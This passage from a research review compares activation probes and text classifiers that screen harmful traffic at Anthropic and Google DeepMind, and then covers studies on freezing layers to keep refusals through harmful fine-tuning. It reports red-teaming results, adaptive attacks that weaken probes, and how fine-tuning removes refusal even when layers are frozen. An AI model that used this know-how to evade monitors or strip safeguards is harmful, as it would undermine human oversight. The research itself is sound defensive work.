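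These gains are measured against the last layer, so they probably overstate the gain over the best single layer. As in the single-layer sweeps, the most useful depths differed between models. MLPM relied mainly on middle layers in Mistral, where the gain was largest, and on the final layers in OLMo2, where it was small. A better single layer might therefore have captured part of Mistral's gain. Qwen3-8B doesn't fit this pattern, because MLPM also favored its middle layers but gained little.

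Meyoyan and Del Corro tested three probes that all read every layer, with no single-layer version for comparison, so their study does not estimate the gain from using all layers. The probes differ in how they combine tokens and layers. On ToxicChat, F1 was 73.5 with simple pooling, 80.5 with learned weights and 84.5 with a small attention network.

They also examined the learned weights and found that no layer dominated. For toxic prompts, the weight was spread over roughly the last 12 of 28 layers. The formula partly guarantees such a spread. For each layer, the probe computes a number s(ℓ) between −1 and 1 from a summary of the tokens, and sets

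weight(ℓ) = e^s(ℓ) / [sum of e^s(k) over all layers k].

There are 29 entries, counting the embedding, so even if one has s = 1 and all the others have s = −1, its weight is only e / (e + 28/e), or about 21%. The probe therefore could not have relied on a single layer, even if that layer had held all the useful information.

The most informative comparison between all-layer detectors and the best single layer is in *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026). Sim and Park tested nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters on seven safety benchmarks. Their single-layer baseline is a logistic regression probe on the last prompt token, at a layer chosen on validation data. They compared it with two detectors that use every layer. The simpler one, MultiLayer-Linear, trains a linear probe at each layer and combines the scores with another logistic regression.

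Geometry-Lite scores each layer by the distance to the class averages, by the distance to the nearest training examples, and with a linear probe. It then uses 13 numbers to describe how each of the three scores changes across the layers, such as the final score, the share of layers on the harmful side and the total movement toward that side. A logistic regression classifies the input from the resulting 39 numbers. The table gives averages over the nine models.

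| Test | Best single layer | MultiLayer-Linear | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all seven benchmarks | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.955 |
| Harmful prompts caught at 5% false positives | 68.6% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Harmful prompts caught at 3% false positives | 56.4% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives | 34.1% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| AUROC, three hard benchmarks | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.883 |
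| AUROC, benchmark held out of training | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.898 |

The gain in AUROC on familiar benchmarks was small, between 0.005 and 0.028 depending on the model, but it corresponded to 6 to 8 percentage points more harmful prompts caught at false positive rates of 3% and 5%. On the three hard benchmarks, the advantage disappeared at the strictest threshold, a 1% false positive rate, where the best single layer caught 20.0% of harmful prompts, MultiLayer-Linear 18.7% and Geometry-Lite 20.6%.

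Using several layers helped more on unfamiliar benchmarks, but the gains were uneven. WildJailbreak and DoNotAnswer account for almost two thirds of Geometry-Lite's average gain on these benchmarks. AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.990 on WildJailbreak but only from 0.754 to 0.763 on BeaverTails.

The layers seem to help mainly as repeated readings of the same judgment. Features describing which side of the boundary each layer's reading falls on, and how far from it, gave an AUROC of 0.954 on their own. Features describing movement from one layer to the next gave only 0.900 and added almost nothing when combined with the first set. If each layer's reading has its own noise, combining the readings reduces that noise, which would also explain why stacking linear scores works about as well as Geometry-Lite.

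The type of probe can matter as much as the number of layers. Sim and Park also combined mean-difference scores from all layers. On familiar benchmarks, this detector had an AUROC of 0.911, below the best single layer. On held-out benchmarks it matched MultiLayer-Linear at 0.889, and on held-out ToxicChat it reached 0.877, against 0.799 for MultiLayer-Linear and 0.751 for the best single layer. A boundary trained to separate the familiar prompts as sharply as possible evidently transferred less well than the difference between class averages. Sim and Park did not test a single-layer mean-difference probe on the held-out benchmarks, so it is unknown how much of the all-layer detector's advantage on ToxicChat required many layers.

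## Probes built for production at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described probes they built to screen real users' traffic. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of Claude, while Google DeepMind's reads a single layer halfway through Gemini. Neither company retrained any part of the guarded model to build its probe.

### A probe that follows the reply

Anthropic's 2025 comparison of probes and retrained layers covered only prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, screens the whole exchange, because some replies look harmless without the prompt they answer. The detector must produce scores while the model is still writing so that the system can stop a reply partway through.

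Their main experiments use Claude Sonnet 4. At each token, the researchers join the activations of all L layers into one long vector and apply a linear classifier:

z(t) = w(1)·h(1, t) + w(2)·h(2, t) + … + w(L)·h(L, t) + b.

The value z(t) is a *logit*, the number that goes into the sigmoid. Each layer has its own weights, so nobody has to choose a layer in advance. SIREN also uses all layers, but it passes them to a neural network, whereas this probe is linear.

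To keep a single odd token from triggering a flag, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over a window of 16 tokens during training:

z̄(t) = (1/16) · [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)].

Suppose that in a window of 16 tokens, z is 12 at one token and −4 at the other 15. The average is (12 − 15 × 4)/16 = −3, which still counts as harmless. Sixteen tokens in a row with z = 4 give an average of 4. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and both shorter and longer windows let more attacks through.

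In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits. Training already includes smoothing, so the training scores are much closer to those the system later acts on than they were for the 2025 moving-average probe.

### Why labels for whole exchanges mislead a token-by-token probe

The training data have one label per exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same 100 tokens about chemistry homework. One is labeled 1 because the user then gets help with a chemical weapon, and the other is labeled 0 because the user then gets exam tips.

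Activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so they are identical throughout the shared opening. Ordinary training would ask the probe to predict 1 and 0 from the same activations. If p is its predicted probability of harm, the combined loss at each shared token is

−ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.5. The probe would learn to treat an innocent homework question as a coin flip. An operator would then have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and would miss more attacks as a result.

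Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates the text there:

weight(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / [sum of e^(z̄(k)/τ) over all positions k].

The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The table applies the formula to two invented exchanges with 200 scored positions each.

| Exchange | Smoothed logits | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
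|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a harmless opening | −4 at 100 positions, then 4 at 100 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with one false peak | −4 at 199 positions, 4 at one | 0.04 | 3.77 |

The probe handles the first exchange correctly, but equal weights produce a large loss because it scores the opening as harmless. The new weights remove almost all of this loss. In the second exchange, the probe's score has a false peak that would have cut off a legitimate reply. This peak adds little to the loss under equal weights but is the main source of loss under the new weights.

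A harmful exchange still contributes to training even if the probe rates every token as harmless. The weights always add up to 1, so most of the weight falls on the tokens with the highest harmfulness scores, and training raises those scores.

Either the smoothing or the weighting alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. The combination also beat two losses based on the highest score so far, one of which came from the original Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their data, because more examples did not improve it.

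### More layers, fewer successful attacks

To test how many layers the probe needs, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat, a public dataset.

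With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Every version with fewer layers did worse. The standard error of the 1.4% would be about 0.14 percentage points if the exchanges were independent, but attempts by the same person often resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The 1.4% counts only attacks that evaded the probe and drew a reply detailed enough to be harmful. Many attempts fail for reasons other than the probe, so the figure is not the share of harmful exchanges that the probe missed. A flag anywhere in the reply counted as a successful defense, even if harmful text had already appeared. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the success of attacks.

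An all-layer probe could have an advantage for two reasons. As Sim and Park's results on open models suggest, several layers may provide repeated readings of the same judgment, which average out some noise. The probe can also isolate what a single layer adds. If it gives layer 20 the weights w and layer 19 the weights −w, its score contains

w·h(20, t) − w·h(19, t) = w·[attention output(20, t) + MLP output(20, t)].

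A probe on layer 20 alone reads only the running total, in which earlier layers' contributions can obscure this update. The ablation doesn't show which explanation is right. It changes the number of trainable weights as well as the number of layers, although a larger probe on one layer still couldn't read the others.

The strict 0.1% threshold may also have increased the benefit, since Sim and Park's gains on familiar benchmarks were clearer at low false positive rates than in AUROC.

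### The cost of reading every layer

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2·L·d operations per token for L layers of width d. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, this is

2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 operations.

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, not counting the part of attention that grows with text length. A separate guard model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token, which is 61,000 times as many as the probe.

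A probe that reads all 32 layers takes 32 times as much arithmetic as one that reads a single layer, but the total is still negligible. A single retrained layer with 200 million parameters would need about 400 million operations per token, roughly 1,500 times as many as the all-layer probe. Developers therefore have little reason to read fewer layers just to save arithmetic.

Reading fewer layers saves storage during training. At two bytes per entry, one layer's activations for a prompt of 900,000 tokens take up about 7 gigabytes, and those of all 32 layers take up about 236. Cunningham and colleagues recompute activations during training because moving them in and out of storage took longer. The Google DeepMind researchers, who read only one layer, recommend saving activations to disk, which makes it faster to try many probe designs.

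### Why the probe and a text classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two classifiers that read the text of the exchange, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of its size. The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller classifier and almost matched the Haiku one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. This weakness would not show up if the threshold were set using ordinary conversations.

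Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. Averaging the logits of the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though the second text classifier takes far more computation than a probe. The two text classifiers' rankings of the red-team exchanges also correlated more with each other than the probe's ranking did with the Haiku classifier's.

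Lower correlation helps because an average only cancels errors that the detectors do not share. If two detectors have errors with the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is

σ · √((1 + ρ)/2).

If each detector's logit on difficult attacks is normally distributed, with a mean 1 above the threshold and a standard deviation of 1, each detector misses about 16% of these attacks.

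| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 15.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 10.7% |

Scores on harmless exchanges vary less too, so the operator can lower the threshold without causing more false alarms, which reduces the misses further.

The correlation between two detectors' scores is only a rough measure of shared errors, because it also reflects real differences in how harmful the exchanges are. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they should. This matters little for the pairing of the probe with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights were already close to the best.

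Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes the improvement to the probe and the text classifier each detecting things the other can't. But the probe also uses a different, larger model than the Haiku classifier does. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might make errors that differ just as much from the Haiku classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues trained such a classifier to label data for the probe but did not include it in their comparison of pairs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of using activations from the effect of using a different model.

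### The complete system on real traffic

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using both logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is slightly on the harmless side of zero. At this point, the 2025 cascade discarded the first score and used only the second.

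Anthropic ran the system on production traffic in December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, which tests a system on real requests without letting it affect the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of it, leaving 0.05% of all traffic flagged. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run the larger Claude Opus 4.

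People then spent about 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system, for bounties of up to $35,000. They found one *high-risk vulnerability*, an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares this result with those of earlier systems.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
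|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the evidence for better protection is weak. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, the chance of finding at most one would be 48% at that rate and about 12% even at the oldest system's rate. The guarded models, half of the questions and the bounty rules also changed between some of the tests.

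Nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Bounty program participants had not found one against the earlier cascade of text classifiers either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Finding no such attack in one round of testing is therefore limited reassurance.

These figures are for the whole system, not the probe alone. The red-teamers had to get past Sonnet 4.5's own refusals, the probe and the text classifier, so a failed attempt can't be attributed to any one of them.

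### One middle layer of Gemini

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All their probes used activations from the layer halfway through the model. They list the lack of all-layer probes as a limitation and report no comparison with other layers, so their results don't show whether the middle layer was the best choice.

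The main difficulty they studied was prompt length. Their training set had only 3,175 prompts, none of them long, while the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The mean probe missed most attacks hidden in so much text, and so did an *attention probe*, which learns which tokens to emphasize.

An attention probe first passes each token's activation through a small neural network with two layers, giving a vector y(t). It then computes a weighted average:

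score = sum over t of a(t) · [v·y(t)], where a(t) = e^(q·y(t)) / [sum of e^(q·y(k)) over all tokens k].

The learned vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines how harmful it looks. The complete probe adds up several such scores, called *heads*, each with its own q and v.

Suppose an attack takes up ten tokens, each with q·y = 4, and all other tokens have q·y = 0. Each attack token then gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of any other token. The attack receives about 22% of the total weight in a 2,000-token prompt, but only 0.06% in a 900,000-token prompt, where it barely affects the score.

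Kramár and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this dilution. *MultiMax* takes the highest value of v·y(t) for each head, which again makes it vulnerable to false peaks in long harmless texts. *Rolling attention* computes the weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. This reduces the effect of a false peak at one token if the probe also gives weight to its neighbors.

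The table shows error rates for the main designs and for Gemini models given written instructions to classify the prompt. The last column is an average over nine test sets that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
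| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |
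| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 2.21% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts worked as well as changing its design, so the middle layer contained enough information to find the attacks. But the long prompts raised the cost of training 22-fold, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Rolling attention performed almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

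Some differences in the table are small in absolute terms. The rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that test set probably had 61 conversations. A difference of 3.3 percentage points would then be two conversations.

### Probes against prompted Gemini models

A variant of rolling attention had a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than that of Flash or Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperformed all the language models. The best probes outperformed the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose error was 3.71%, and came close to the larger models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

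The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues state weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. But their reported errors match the individual rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 rather than 5. With the stated weights, Flash would still have the lowest error, at about 3.1%, but Pro and rolling attention would be nearly equal, at about 4.2%.

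Differences between probe designs are easier to trust than this comparison with language models. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This selection typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas the median rolling attention probe had a test error about 3.7 points lower than the median linear mean probe.

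Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, also searched for better probe designs. After about 2,500 attempts, it had found variants of MultiMax, the best with a weighted error of 2.53%. The search used some long prompts for feedback, so the best variant's good result on long prompts is a less independent test than rolling attention's.

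The plain attention probe was among the best probes on Gemma-2-9B in tests on public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source. Rolling attention therefore mainly helps with long inputs, and a service that handles only short ones might not benefit from it.

The final Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never flags an exchange without a second check. The Gemini cascade had a lower error than Flash alone while sending fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

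### Shifts that better pooling did not solve

Rolling attention still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. The training set contained only 41 such attacks, so more examples might help. Rolling attention also missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten, twice as many as Flash did, but it missed 2.4% of a collection of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash. No detector was best on every test set, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

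Production systems can also introduce small, unintended changes in a model's activations, depending on how many requests the model processes at once and the numerical precision it uses. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes of three designs under such changes and found them harmless for probes that read the prompt. A developer can therefore train such a probe under one setup and run it under another.

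Typing errors have a larger effect. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo strongly rotates the activation at the affected token, but the change fades quickly over the following tokens. A probe that takes the maximum over single tokens could be especially vulnerable to typos, while averaging over 10 or 16 tokens should dampen their effect. Neither company's tests isolate this effect.

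Attackers who optimize against a probe can weaken it, and Kramár and colleagues say their own methods do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but the red-teaming of the combined system did not test this claim for the probe. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, propose making the detector depend on a secret key. They fine-tune the guarded model so that its activations move in a secret direction when a reply violates a policy. This made evasion substantially harder than with earlier methods, but it requires changing the guarded model, which ordinary probes do not.

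### Different thresholds for cyber misuse

Both companies have deployed probes against cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now used in Gemini products. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag potential misuse while Claude generates a reply. *Section 3*, which summarizes part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes probe classifiers that monitor three categories of cyber use in that model.

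Harmful cybersecurity requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. The Gemini researchers chose their thresholds mainly to avoid flagging ordinary traffic, which includes much harmless programming. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cyber classifiers to block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, to be more confident of catching dangerous ones. Anthropic does not say whether these classifiers are probes, but probes involve the same tradeoff. A probe that looks weak at the Gemini threshold could be useful at the Fable threshold if users accept more refusals.

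## Freezing layers to protect refusal during later fine-tuning

A company that adapts a chat model to its own data usually fine-tunes a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. This can weaken the refusals even when the data look harmless, and a hundred harmful examples can remove them almost completely. If refusal depended on a small group of layers, the model's developer could freeze those layers and let the company train the rest.

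### The search for safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that four chat models each had a short run of neighboring layers, in the middle of the stack, that was crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. They call these the *safety layers*. In seminar slides on the paper, Baek describes how they found these layers.

Li and colleagues first measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activations for pairs of requests. Some pairs had two normal requests, and others had one normal and one malicious request. In the middle layers, a clear gap in similarity appeared between the two kinds of pair, so the models had begun to treat malicious requests differently there. The base versions, available for three of the four models, did not show this gap. Li and colleagues concluded that safety training creates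 the safety layers.

The gap shows only roughly where the band starts and ends. To find the edges, the researchers multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant above 1, counted how many hard negatives the model now refused, and then extended the range one layer at a time. If the added layer contributes to safety, the model should refuse more of these harmless questions. If it doesn't, it dilutes the effect of the others and the count should fall. Shrinking the weights instead made the models less safe.

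| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Share of the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6 to 12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6 to 14 | 28% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6 to 11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11 to 15 | 16% |

The cosines compare how the model represents requests, while the count of refused questions measures its behavior. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that harmfulness and refusal are partly separate signals, so the edges in the table mark a region that influences refusal.

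### Freezing the band on ordinary and backdoor data

Li and colleagues then froze the safety layers and fine-tuned the rest of each model on either ordinary instruction data or backdoor data, which teach a model to drop its refusals when a trigger appears. These models gave harmful answers much less often than fully fine-tuned models and learned their new tasks about equally well. Baek also lists harmful data among the tests, and names the small number of models and a private dataset of 721 items as limitations.

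The result is useful to a provider whose customers have no bad intentions. It is weaker evidence that safety resides in the frozen layers, because freezing other layers can also help. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that give the model a new identity, after which 99.80% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Freezing the bottom three layers lowered this to 79.61%, and freezing the bottom six to 1.15%. At most one of those six layers is in the band that Li and colleagues found in the same model.

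Neither experiment involved someone who wanted to remove the refusals and knew which layers were frozen.

### Activation patching and the transition depth

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then measured the refusal rate on AdvBench prompts, counting a reply as a refusal if it was fluent and contained a standard phrase such as "I cannot" near the start.

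Before freezing any layers, they located the damage by *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The original model and the damaged one process the same request. At a chosen layer ℓ, the original model's activations replace the damaged model's throughout the request and at every token of the reply, and the damaged model's remaining layers continue from there. A patch at layer ℓ undoes everything that fine-tuning changed up to that layer and leaves all later changes in place.

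Let r(ℓ) be the refusal rate with a patch at layer ℓ. At the last layer L, the patch hands over the original model's finished activations, so r(L) is the ceiling. Lee and colleagues define the *transition depth* as

ℓ* = the shallowest measured layer at which r(ℓ) ≥ r(L)/2.

The choice of one half matters little, because recovery is abrupt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 100 harmful examples, patching layer 12 gave a refusal rate of 0.00 to 0.05 over three training runs. Patching layer 15 gave 0.77 to 0.91, and patching layer 18 gave 0.90 to 0.93. The transition is at layer 15 in all three runs. (Lee and colleagues count layers from zero, so the 32 layers are 0 to 31.)

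To test whether any large, unfamiliar activation would trigger a generic refusal, the researchers also copied activations from the original model while it was reading a different request. When that request was harmless, the refusal rate never exceeded 0.10. When it was another harmful request, the rate was about half of the ceiling at layers 18 and 23 and close to the full ceiling at layer 27. So the patch has to carry information about harm or refusal. In the middle layers, it works better if it comes from the request the model is answering, but by layer 27 a patch from almost any harmful request works nearly as well.

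The depth of the transition depends on the amount of harmful data. In all six models, the transition was deeper after fine-tuning on 100 examples than on the smallest number that removed refusals, though it did not move between 50 and 100. Its depth also differs between models, from a little under halfway through the layers in Tulu-3-8B to about 80% of the way through in Yi-1.5-9B.

### Freezing everything up to the transition

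If the original activations at the transition layer are enough to bring refusals back, a natural defense is to freeze every layer up to it. This is stricter than freezing only a middle band because it keeps the activations up to the transition layer exactly as they were. Lee and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with all layers up to the transition frozen. The table shows results after 100 harmful examples, with ranges over three runs.

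| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before | Refusal after | Transition, nothing frozen | Transition, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 31 | 35–40 |
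| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 36–40 | 43 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the same refusal rate with more than half of its layers frozen as with no protection. The position of the frozen layers also made no difference to explicit refusals at this dose. Freezing the same number of layers at the top of the stack instead left refusal rates of 0.00 to 0.07 across the six models.

The experiment's design partly explains why the transition moved above the boundary. Below the boundary, the fine-tuned model is identical to the original, so a patch there can't restore anything. But the design doesn't determine how far the transition moves, or that refusals disappear despite the freezing. In most models the transition settled a few layers above the boundary. In Llama it moved about ten layers, and patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost nothing.

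In the Llama model, freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15. Freezing layers 0 to 11 left it at layer 15 in one run and moved it to layer 18 in the other two. The transition moved far up only when the frozen layers included its original position, and freezing layers 0 to 23 pushed it further, to about layer 29 or 30.

Patching in the opposite direction supports this. Lee and colleagues took activations from the Llama model fine-tuned with layers 0 to 17 frozen and copied them into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this cut the original model's refusal rate from at least 0.93 to zero. Activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the refusal rate at 0.70 or higher at the same layers.

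The researchers also tested the safety-layer bands that Li and colleagues had published, on the same four models. With those layers frozen, refusal rates fell from at least 0.93 to between 0.00 and 0.19 after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. On all four models, the results were indistinguishable from those of freezing an equally wide band higher in the stack. Gemma-2b-it came closest to showing a difference, with refusal rates of 0.12 to 0.19 when the safety layers were frozen and 0.04 to 0.15 when the other band was.

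This shows that the published bands do not protect against someone who fine-tunes on only harmful answers. It is consistent with the original results, since ordinary instructions and backdoor data put much less pressure on refusal than such a training set. Freezing a middle band also leaves the bottom layers free to change, and when Lee and colleagues let only the bottom four layers change, refusal rates fell to 0.32 or lower in all six models.

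The most extreme freezes preserved much of the refusal in two models. With only the last layer free, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90% to 96% of harmful prompts and OLMo-2-7B refused 66% to 73%, while the other four models refused at most 13%. Even where this freeze works, it may leave little room for the fine-tuning a customer wants, because training the last layer alone can't change much about a model.

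### Fewer refusals, but also fewer harmful answers

A reply can contain no refusal and still not help with a harmful request, so Lee and colleagues used a second scorer, Llama Guard 3 8B, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. By this measure, freezing the layers up to the transition reduced the share of unsafe replies in all six models. In OLMo-2-13B, the share fell from 89–95% with nothing frozen to 23–63% with the lower layers frozen. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 94–98% to 89–92%. Freezing the same number of layers at the top barely reduced the share.

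The difference comes from replies that contain no standard refusal phrase but that Llama Guard rated safe. They made up 7% of the replies with nothing frozen and 30%, or 535 of 1,800, with the lower layers frozen. Only one of the 535 was garbled or repetitive, and two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program that steals data from a company, for instance, the Llama model repeated the request as the start of a sentence and finished it by saying that doing so was illegal and unethical.

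Such a reply gives the user nothing, yet the phrase-based scorer counts it as a failure to refuse. The models may reply this way because the frozen layers still register that the request is harmful, while the trained layers above have learned never to begin with a refusal, but the experiment doesn't test this. The protection is also partial. In five of the six models, most replies were still unsafe on average, and in Llama about nine in ten were.

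### Restoring refusal and protecting it

The patching and freezing results can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The damaged Llama model refuses when it is given the original activations up to layer 15, but the retrained one doesn't refuse even with the original weights up to layer 17. To see how this could happen, suppose, as a simplification, that the lower and upper layers each add a number to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the sum is above zero.

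| Model | Lower layers | Upper layers | Sum | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 4 | Refuses |
| All layers fine-tuned on harmful data | −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | Complies |
| Same model, lower layers patched | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuned with lower layers frozen | 3 | −5 | −2 | Complies |

When every layer can change, fine-tuning does most of its damage to refusal in the lower layers and leaves the upper layers nearly intact, as patching correctly shows. But training can also make the upper layers override the lower ones, and it does so when the lower layers are frozen.

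Patching shows that the original lower layers are sufficient for refusal when combined with the upper layers from the first fine-tuning run. For a defense to work, they must be sufficient with every set of upper layers that further training could produce. A single patched model can't support that much stronger claim.

Layers interact in more complicated ways than two numbers in a sum, and Lee and colleagues do not rule out that changes in the upper layers also did harm in combination with the damaged lower ones. But they found good evidence that the refusal signal remains vulnerable throughout the model's layers. Deleting the refusal direction in the original model's final layer alone eliminated refusals. A signal must pass through every layer after the one that computes it before it affects the output, so any of those later layers can cancel it.

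Research on editing facts had already encountered the same problem. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could recall correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. They also rewrote each fact by editing the weights of a single layer.

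Tracing, which is meant to show where a model stores a fact, barely helped predict how well edits to that fact would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, edit success was slightly negatively correlated with the tracing result. Edits to the most commonly edited layers worked even for the many facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere.

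Freezing is only partly analogous to editing, because it is meant to preserve a behavior rather than change one. In both cases, the measurement identifies one place where an intervention has an effect, but the practical result depends on what all the other layers can do.

### When a freeze does help

Freezing the lower layers protects refusal well on some models when the training set contains few harmful examples. The next table gives refusal rates after fine-tuning on small sets made up only of harmful examples. The number of examples differs between models because some stop refusing sooner than others.

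| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Equally many top layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

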